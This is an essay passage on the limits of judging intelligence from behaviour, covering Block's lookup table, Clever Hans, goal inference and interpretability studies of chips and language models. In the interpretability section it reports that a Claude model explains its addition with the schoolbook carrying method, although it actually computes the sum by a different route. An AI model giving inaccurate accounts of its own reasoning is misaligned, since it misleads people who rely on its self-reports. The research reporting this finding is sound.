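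The best example of such agreement may be the Elo rating. Suppose that games between Anna and Boris put her 200 points above him, and games between Boris and Clara put him 200 points above her. Anna should then be 400 points above Clara, and the formula predicts that she will score about 0.91 per game against her, which they can test by playing. Real results fit such predictions only roughly, but well enough for tournament organisers to rely on the ratings. The predictions could have failed completely. If three people play rock-paper-scissors and each always makes a different choice, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so no ratings could describe their results. Chess players mostly fall into a single order, which people discovered from the results of games alone.

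## What behaviour cannot settle

Two chess players can have the same rating but find their moves in different ways. One may calculate long lines of play, while the other remembers thousands of similar positions. Their results don't show who does which, though a close study of their moves might. But sometimes, as with some electrical circuits, no test from outside could show what is inside.

### Two boxes

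Suppose two sealed boxes each have a pair of terminals. In box A, a 12-volt source drives current through two 4-ohm resistors in series, and the terminals are at the two ends of the second resistor. In box B, a 6-volt source and a 2-ohm resistor are connected in series between the terminals.

With nothing connected to the terminals, the resistors in box A share the 12 volts equally, so both boxes have 6 volts across their terminals. Suppose a 1-ohm load is then connected to each box. Box B now has 3 ohms in its circuit, so its source drives 6/3 = 2 amperes through the load. In box A, the load and the second resistor are in parallel, with a combined resistance of 0.8 ohms, so the source drives 12/4.8 = 2.5 amperes. Half an ampere goes through the second resistor and 2 amperes go through the load, the same as with box B.

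Other loads don't distinguish the boxes either, because both obey the same equation, V = 6 − 2I. Helmholtz in 1853 and Léon Thévenin in 1883 showed that any network of steady sources and ordinary resistors behaves, at two terminals, like a single source and a single resistor. Infinitely many circuits would therefore give the same readings as box B, and more readings wouldn't narrow them down.

The boxes do differ, however, in how much heat they give off. With nothing connected, the source in box A still drives 1.5 amperes through its own two resistors, which give off 18 watts of heat, while box B gives off none. When they supply a current I, box A gives off 18 + 2I² watts and box B gives off 2I², so the difference is always 18 watts, which anyone could feel by touching the boxes. If the source in box A were a 50 ampere-hour car battery, it would also run flat after about 33 hours with nothing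 connected. Thévenin's theorem covers only the voltages and currents at the terminals, and it assumes that the sources never run down.

The questions behaviour leaves open depend on what the observer may measure. But measuring heat as well still doesn't settle what is in the box. A copy of box B with a separate 18-watt heater inside would match box A at the terminals and in the heat it gives off.

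### Moore's machines

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied the same problem for machines that respond to a series of inputs. Each machine has a limited number of internal states, and each state has an output, such as a lamp that is on or off. Each input, such as the press of a button, moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one. An observer can press the buttons and watch the lamp but cannot see the states.

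Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp has stayed off for a thousand presses. The box may be a machine whose lamp never comes on, or one that counts the presses and turns on its lamp at the 1,001st. Both would have behaved the same way so far. However long the observer continues, everything he has seen will fit more than one machine, and those machines will behave differently later.

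A limit on the number of states changes this. If the observer knows that the box has at most 500 states, he can stop after 500 presses. Counting the start, he has observed it 501 times, so it must have been in some state twice. With only one button, it can only repeat itself from there, so the lamp will never come on. Moore showed that such a limit also lets an observer identify a machine with several buttons, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and that no two of its states behave alike in every test.

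The experiment may still take far too long to carry out. A lock that opens when the last twelve digits match its code needs only 13 states, but an observer might have to press about 10¹² digits before it opened. At one digit per second, that would take over 30,000 years. Even if he succeeded, his table of states would not explain how the lock works inside, because the same table could describe a lock made of cogs or one made of transistors.

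### Block's lookup table

Moore's results bear on minds because people often judge a mind by a short series of questions and answers. In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), thought this test depended too much on the judge. He pointed to a program of about two hundred lines, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program could respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

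Block therefore considered a stricter behavioural definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The machine's programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. The machine only searches the list, so if it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it.

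Block denies that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning, even though people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. He tells a story, which he was told is true, about a man who plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. The man does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves on the other's board. Anyone who learned this would stop admiring his chess, but wouldn't feel that the meaning of "good at chess" had changed. People already accept that an impressive performance can mislead them about who has the ability.

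Block thinks that a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds process information very differently. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent for this reason. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain richness in how it processes information. This seems fair, since people could tell that a paper clip isn't alive long before they could say what life is.

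### Would a limit on size rule it out?

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. There are about 10^2954 ways to fill 2,000 characters from a 30-letter alphabet, though most are gibberish. Block gets a lower figure by supposing that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test contains a hundred sentences, which makes 10^1500 conversations. The programmers could save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's fifty sentences count. That still leaves about 10^750 entries, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the atoms would run out after the judge had typed about 54 characters.

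Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out the physical limits more carefully in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He considered both how much information space can hold and how long it takes to fetch. A machine that must answer within ten seconds, for example, can't use anything stored more than five light-seconds away. He summarised the result in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015): a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

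Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and a single imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. In response to an objection from Daniel Dennett, he also considers an amended definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without explosive growth in the amount of searching. Block answers that anyone who accepts this has given up the behavioural definition, because the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

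Block seems right about the definition. But an observer who wants to know whether the machine in front of him is intelligent doesn't need a definition that covers every imaginable world. He can see that the machine fits on a desk, and a table of 10^750 entries physically couldn't. He can measure the machine's size, like the heat from box A, without opening the case, but neither is an answer to a question he has typed, so his argument relies on physics and measurement as well as behaviour. He would also have to rule out a radio in the case through which an intelligent person was replying.

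Shieber goes further and argues that the test can reveal whether a machine meets the extra conditions. This is plausible for pure memorising, because the judge can continue the conversation until any table of stored replies runs out. But as with Moore's machines, a limit on size rules out some mechanisms without showing which one the machine uses.

Such a limit wouldn't rule out several of Block's other machines. One combines a small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and only has to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and wanders off the subject. Another calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and types whatever that person would have typed. Block thinks this one isn't intelligent either, though he admits he hasn't given a full argument. It is a much weaker example than the lookup table, because the calculation would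 have to reproduce everything that goes on in the person's brain, including whatever makes the person intelligent, and it is hard to see what could be missing.

### Memorising and knowing

A recent preprint tries to turn the difference between Block's machine and an intelligent one into a formula. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes the number N of independent outputs that a system can produce and the number of bits C that it takes to describe the system. Its "intelligence density" is then

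log₂ N / C.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of one-digit products has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is 567 bits and the density is about 0.011. About 100 bits of extra rules, for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, turn the table into a method that works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 664. Dividing this by the new total of 667 bits gives a density of about 1. The density rises further for longer numbers, although the rules stay the same.

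On Choi's account, a system knows a subject if its density can rise without limit as the subject grows while its description stays fixed, and memorises the subject if each extension needs more storage. Block's machine memorises, because a longer conversation would need an enormously larger table.

This captures a real difference, which schoolteachers already test for when they set sums that aren't in the textbook. But the formula needs a lot of caution, partly because it counts independent outputs loosely. For example, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 2 × 6 all make 12, and the 81 entries contain only 36 different products. That hardly affects the trend for long numbers. A more serious problem is that a method for adding numbers passes the test for knowing just as a human brain does. The test may separate memorising from generalising, but few people would say it can tell whether something is intelligent.

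Choi also lists language models among the systems that know, but grants that nobody has counted their independent outputs. The argument for including them isn't entirely consistent. Choi first says that a network without loops can handle only a fixed range of inputs, and so cannot know anything in this sense, but a little later uses such a network as an example of generalising.

Nobody can calculate the density from behaviour alone. Suppose two boxes both multiply numbers of up to six digits correctly, one using a table and the other a method. An observer at the keyboard can count their identical answers, but has to know something about the inside of each box to find C.

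### Clever Hans

Outside philosophy, much simpler things than a lookup table have fooled observers. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing the public a horse called Hans who seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and spell, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, examined him that September and found no trickery. Hans could answer questions from strangers when von Osten wasn't there, which seemed to rule out a secret signal between them.

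The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. Hans nearly always got the answer wrong if the questioner didn't know it. Hans also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people bent forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst later took the horse's part himself, tapping out numbers that people were thinking of, and found that about nine in ten of them gave him enough of a cue.

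The commission described the horse's behaviour correctly but was wrong about what caused it. It treated Hans alone as the black box, but the system that did the arithmetic included the questioner. The man who copies moves between two grandmasters would similarly mislead a spectator who could see only one board.

But Pfungst found the mistake with better behavioural tests, without having to examine the horse's brain, just as Fabre learned more about his wasps by moving their crickets. The case is therefore more a warning against judging intelligence carelessly from behaviour than an example of something behaviour cannot settle. The public wasn't completely wrong to be impressed, because Hans could read tiny movements that thirteen commissioners had failed to see, even though he couldn't add.

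### A machine with an unknown purpose

Von Osten's visitors at least knew what a right answer would be. An observer who doesn't know what a system is trying to do can't check whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky considered this problem by imagining that he lands on an alien planet and finds a metal machine. Large currents flow through its cables, which are made of an excellent superconductor, and dozens of gears mesh perfectly. He has no idea what the machine is for, but it seems obvious that something intelligent made it. This is a problem for defining intelligence as success in reaching goals, because he seems to recognise the maker's intelligence without knowing its goal.

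His solution is that many different goals require the same intermediate steps. Whatever the machine is for, its makers probably wanted it to keep working, so they needed a material that keeps its shape. They also needed to move force from one part to another, and gears do this whatever the force is for. Shapes cut at random and set turning against each other would nearly always jam or fly apart. An observer can therefore see that the gears solve a problem without knowing the machine's purpose.

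Yudkowsky admits that this assumes the aliens' goals have some order. He needn't expect any particular goal, but if their goals changed at random from moment to moment, durable metal would be no more useful to them than dust, and nothing they made would look like a success.

One reader warned him that he was close to repeating the watchmaker argument. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley argued that someone who found a watch on a heath would conclude it had a maker, and that animals, whose parts fit together even better, must have had one too. He replied that Paley was right that living things are highly optimised, and wrong only in concluding that God had optimised them. Aliens are a much more modest hypothesis than God, since we already know that the universe can produce intelligent beings.

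This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Darwin showed that optimisation needs no intelligence. In 2013 biologists reported that the young of a jumping insect, the planthopper *Issus*, have interlocking gear teeth at the tops of their hind legs, which make both legs push off at almost exactly the same moment. Perfectly meshed gears are therefore good evidence of an optimisation process, but that process could be natural selection. To conclude that the machine had intelligent makers, the explorer would have to know that metal gears and superconducting cables don't grow on that planet.

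Recognising design also requires knowing what nature can produce without a designer. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared a heap of mud with a crystal of salt in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. Describing every grain in the mud would take an immense amount of information, while a few sentences would describe the crystal. Yet the crystal is far better evidence of a designer, because salt naturally forms cubes. A regular pattern can also have a natural source. In 1967, astronomers picked up a radio signal that pulsed every 1.34 seconds with extraordinary regularity, and half-seriously labelled it LGM, for "little green men". It came from a spinning neutron star, and none of them had known that such a star could produce that signal.

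### Goals and rationality

Yudkowsky could guess that the aliens wanted to transmit force because he assumed they were good at getting what they want. Without that assumption, he could infer very little about their goals from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R describes what the agent wants. A planner p describes how the agent turns wants into actions, including its skills, habits and mistakes. Together they have to produce the agent's policy π, which is what it does in every possible situation:

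p(R) = π.

An observer can at best learn an agent's policy π, and many different pairs of planner p and reward R produce the same π. Kasparov may want to win at chess and be very good at choosing moves that lead to winning. He may instead want to lose, but always choose the moves that serve this wish worst. Or he may want nothing and just make those moves. All three explanations fit every game he has played and every game he could ever play.

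Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program. Given a program for Kasparov's moves, a few more lines are enough to describe him as perfectly rational and wanting to make exactly those moves, or as perfectly perverse and wanting to avoid them. These empty explanations are almost as short as any explanation could be. They argued that the explanation people actually believe is probably longer, because it has to specify both what Kasparov wants and where he falls short, such as when he is tired.

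All the explanations predict the same moves, so choosing between them doesn't affect a bet on Kasparov's next game. It does affect any statement about how good he is at getting what he wants. Measured against a club player in his place, Kasparov's win over Mr. G came to about 10 bits of optimisation power. If he wanted to lose, the same win scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good for him. Similarly, the aliens would build the same machine if they hated meshing gears and always did the opposite of what suited them.

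People don't worry about this with each other, because they don't start from behaviour alone. Someone who sees a man drop a cup and swear assumes that he wanted to hold on to it, not that he wanted to drop it and swears when he is pleased. The observer relies on what he knows about people, starting with himself. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions like these, which have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. They are much safer to make about a neighbour than about an alien.

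### Language models and other people

In 2026, a public dispute arose over whether similar assumptions are safe for large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that current models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They reasoned that we don't look inside other people's heads to assess their intelligence but "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and that we should assess artificial systems the same way.

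Erika Johnson explained in an article for the four researchers' university that the evidence comes in three levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation. In March 2025 another group at the university found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The next level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human has made. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody demands more than this of other people.

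Critics point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who needed a single year. This answer depends on how intelligence is defined. The two masters are equally good at chess, but on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, the faster learner could well be more intelligent, and their games would not show the difference.

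*Nature* published both the article and replies to it. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that people and language models are not the same kind of black box. In his view, nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do. Language models, by contrast, are built on a known principle, the statistical prediction of text, which already explains their behaviour without any need to add intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he wrote that a system whose design and objective we know is complex but not mysterious.

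There is an asymmetry here, but this account of it has two serious faults. First, the principle of predicting text applies equally to a model that solves an olympiad problem and to one that writes nonsense, so it can't explain why the first succeeds. Second, knowing what engineers trained a system to do is like knowing that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring. This roughly explains why the system exists, but not the mechanism by which it finds an answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

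The second fault is that, to change his mind, Vannacci asks for proof that a model's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can account for. No physical system could meet this standard. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by how their brains work, people would fail it too, although they would be no less intelligent than before. Dennett's chess program in the Game of Life would also fail, even though it plays chess, because one short rule accounts for every cell on the grid.

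The philosopher Tim Maudlin put the asymmetry better in a comment at Daily Nous. He argued that an inference from behaviour should take account of everything else we know, including how the behaviour came about. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would not be enough if the shopper knew that skilled people had spent years making imitation apples and that some might be on the shelf.

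We don't look inside other people's heads, but we already know roughly what is there: a human brain that developed much as our own did. Similarly, a buyer who knows that a factory makes only box B doesn't need to open one, because he can confirm that it works with a single reading at the terminals.

The same exam result can be stronger evidence of understanding in one case than in another. Suppose an examiner thinks a candidate is as likely to understand a subject as not, and that anyone who understands it has a 90 per cent chance of passing. A student without a phone who doesn't understand the subject might have a 1 per cent chance of passing, so if a student passes, the examiner should be about 99 per cent confident that he understands it. A machine that doesn't understand the subject but has read most of the internet, possibly including the exam, might have a 30 per cent chance. If the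 machine passes, the examiner should be only 75 per cent confident that it understands.

This is a real worry. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that developers increasingly train their systems on the tests themselves or on material that closely resembles them. Examiners can reduce the problem by setting new questions, as the ARC-AGI-3 games tried to do, and Astra learned those games quickly. Unsolved mathematical problems are another good test, because the model can't have read the answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models have solved some, but cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these solutions mostly came from searching through known techniques and recombining them very fast. That may be so, but Block's machine couldn't do even that, and human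 mathematicians recombine known techniques too.

They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, the judges often lowered their confidence or declined to decide, while the models tended to give a confident rating. The ratings alone didn't show this important difference, but the researchers found it by observing more behaviour, as Pfungst did with Hans. A difference in process also isn't enough to show that the models lack intelligence, since by that reasoning Block's Martians would lack it too.

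Maudlin thinks language models have shown that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe, as Block's machine would have to be. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Choi, however, puts a large model at around 10¹² parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, so it can't contain a stored reply to each of 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. It could still be something like Block's hybrid, with many remembered passages and many tricks. That becomes less likely if it correctly answers new questions that the tricks shouldn't be able to answer, but an observer who sees only its answers has to guess what the tricks are.

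## What is learned by opening an intelligent system

The makers of a language model can read and change every number inside it, while an outside observer sees only its answers. Even with this access, the makers may not know how the model produces those answers, just as someone who has dissected a hand may still have no idea why muscles move.

### What a mechanistic account has to explain

The British neuroscientist David Marr thought that to fully understand an information-processing machine, people need to know what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A shop's till, for example, computes sums. Addition suits the job because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The till might add decimal digits and carry, or work in binary,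 and it might be made of cogs or transistors. A repairman could know all about the cogs without knowing why shops need sums, and the reverse could be true of a customer.

In 1975 the American philosopher Robert Cummins described how the three answers fit together. To explain a system's ability, we break it down into simpler abilities of the system's parts and show how the organisation of those parts produces it. A factory can make cars because one station welds, another paints, and the cars pass through them in the right order. For Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to the ability we are explaining. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain circulation.

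Cummins added that this kind of analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind. Saying that a chess champion's brain contains a "good-move finder" names a part, but that part's ability is as hard to explain as the champion's.

### Deep Blue

People can answer all of Marr's questions about Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov. It had to choose the move that guaranteed it the best position, whatever its opponent did. To do this, it looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each position it reached, and worked backwards from those scores.

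Suppose the computer has two possible moves. The opponent's possible replies to the first lead to scores of +3 and −1, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and +2. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the computer, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +1. The computer plays the second, even though the first could have led to +3.

The program can also skip much of the work. If it has already found a move that guarantees +1, and one reply to another move leaves it with −1, it can reject that other move without examining the remaining replies. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three for each side) leads to about 1.8 billion positions. In the best case, this shortcut reduces them to about 86,000.

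An evaluation function scored positions by adding up points for about 8,000 features, such as an exposed king or a rook with a clear line. The machine used 480 chips that IBM had built for chess to generate moves and compute these scores, while an ordinary parallel computer directed the search. Together they examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second. Each part did something much simpler than playing chess, so the account meets Cummins's standard.

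Deep Blue's designers could still not foresee its moves. At 100 million positions per second, a three-minute search covers 18 billion positions, and a person checking one per second would need about 570 years. But the designers could explain a move afterwards. Near the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue made a strange rook move. According to the writer Nate Silver, who interviewed the designer Murray Campbell, a bug had made the program choose at random, while Kasparov suspected that the move reflected very deep calculation. Nobody could have told which explanation was right by studying the move alone.

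*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts Deep Blue as progress in understanding intelligence, because people wrote its code by hand and know all the principles it uses. Deep Blue is certainly a good reply to anyone who thinks champion chess needs something beyond mechanism, but it may have taught us only how one chess player works.

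Different materials or procedures can produce the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Kasparov examined at most a few chess positions per second and relied on judgement built up over decades. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It searched fewer than 100,000 positions per second and beat a leading program that searched many millions. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to play fast online games at grandmaster level without explicit search, although it had learned from the scores of a program that did search.

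Hardly any part of Deep Blue's mechanism appears in all of these players. They all somehow distinguish good positions or moves from bad ones, but that is close to what a spectator already knew. If they have something more interesting in common, it would have to be a more general principle that fits a chip, a network and a brain equally well, so a list of Deep Blue's parts is the wrong place to look for it.

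### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody designed the brain, so neuroscientists have to discover what its parts do. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understood, to test whether the methods can do this. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console of the late 1970s. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped all 3,510 of its main transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that could run games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as one of its behaviours.

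Researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still produce the first picture of each of three games, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, which presumably one game needed at the start and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

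They also recorded when each transistor switched on, as neuroscientists record the firing of nerve cells. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot on the screen. None of these was directly involved in producing that brightness, though in a brain the same result might suggest cells that detect it. With another method, they looked for regions whose activity helps to predict activity elsewhere. This correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

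Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but not how the chip processes information. An electrical engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds them, and stores the result. None of the analyses produced anything like this. More data would not have helped, because they already had the state of every transistor at every moment. They could simulate the chip perfectly from its complete wiring diagram, but they could have done so while learning almost nothing about what an adder is.

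The test was somewhat unfair to neuroscience. The difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders lies mainly in the program on the game cartridge, so searching for it among the processor's transistors was bound to mislead. Brains also have some areas with fairly specialised jobs, and neurologists have learned a good deal from damage to them. Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is not a brain, and that simpler tasks would have made their experiments more informative. If the chip had repeated a single sum, disabling its transistors might have revealed the adder. They also point out that they could have looked for an adder if they had known processors contain them. Cummins's analysis begins with a chosen ability that needs explaining, and someone who has 3,510 transistors and a video game has to guess which abilities matter.

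### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers by adjustable weights and adds the results. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody writes the procedure the trained network uses to answer an addition problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the procedure the network learned.

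In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their own company, Anthropic. Single units in the model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained an imitation of part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced an answer, then checked their account by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

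For instance, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence of an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

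To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path combines "about 36" and "about 60" to estimate a sum of around 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a stored rule that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

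But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. Its mistakes might not reveal its actual method either. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was 88 instead of 92.

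The stored rule for 6 and 9 also appears where nobody has asked for a sum. In a list of references, the model predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count the years since 1959. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The rule therefore seems to be something the model uses in different tasks, not just a label that the researchers attached to some activity.

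This is a good mechanistic account in Cummins's sense, since estimating, looking up a digit and combining two results are all simpler than adding any two numbers. But this example was selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their imitation also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to use. A reader may know how the model adds 36 and 59 but have little idea how it detects that a journal reference calls for addition.

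Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, chose an easier case so that they could explain it completely. They trained a small network only to add whole numbers, and report that they verified its entire procedure, including the rare cases where errors are easy to miss. So far, accounts of how networks work tend to be complete only for small networks.

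### Words inside the model

In a later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a larger division of labour, drawing on global workspace theory. According to this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many processes share.

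To look for something similar, they measured how a small change in the middle of the network affects what the model may say later. At any point in a text, the network's state in a given layer is a long list of numbers, h. The last layer contains another list, h_final, which determines the next word. The researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over many positions in a thousand texts. The derivative measures how far each number in the last layer moves, at the current word or a later one, when someone slightly changes a number in the middle. Averaging matters because it removes the peculiarities of any one text. What remains is, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to say that word. The researchers call the states that a few of these patterns can make up the "J-space".

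Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in a smaller model.

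Other tasks hardly depended on these patterns. In one test, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network must also have stored the passage's language somewhere else, in a form that the model could use for writing but apparently not for answering questions.

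About 25 of the patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. Yet removing the strongest ones across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, while the model could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Unlike the supposed Donkey Kong transistors, these patterns have a function that makes sense across many tasks.

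The method is less reliable than the best examples suggest. A test with countries, months, animals and number words succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap, and did poorly on number words. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or their method may not find the representation the model uses for them. If the first is right, it could help explain why a model describes its addition wrongly, though the two studies used different models. The method also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary.

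Anthropic invited outside comments, including one from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they note that the study was still changing while they discussed it with the researchers, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it doesn't. The researchers don't claim otherwise, and they list differences from the brain, such as the lack of loops through which a workspace could send signals back. They have found a division of labour, which is closer to an engineer's description of a chip than most lists of features are.

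### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with full access to a system, researchers may find more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which procedure their network used, and where in the network it was carried out.

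The network had two middle layers of three units each, so researchers could test every selection of its parts. They found 85 circuits, meaning smaller networks inside the original, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit as a simple logical operation. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. With five units per layer instead of three, the median number of explanations was about 910,000.

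They also tried a stricter test, like the swap of Texas for California. They took two possible procedures for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing the activity would have exactly the effect each procedure predicted. Both procedures passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

An observer could tell which circuit was in each of the two sealed boxes, despite their identical terminal readings, by opening them. Méloux and colleagues already knew every weight in their network, but the weights didn't determine a single description. Several sets of three legs could hold up a five-legged table, though all five legs bear some weight. Likewise, a circuit that can do the job alone may share the work with the rest of the network, so some of the 85 circuits may be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Some ambiguity would still remain, because "A or B, but not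 both" and "A without B, or B without A" are different procedures for getting the same result.

Whether it matters that more than one explanation fits a network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does so reliably. It is harder to find out how the network actually works, because choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

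Their networks were tiny, and fewer explanations fit the ones trained on several tasks at once, perhaps because those had less spare capacity. A large language model has to do a great many tasks, so the problem may be milder there. But nobody can check every circuit in a large model. The account of how Claude adds has passed some demanding tests, but there could still be other explanations that nobody has looked for.

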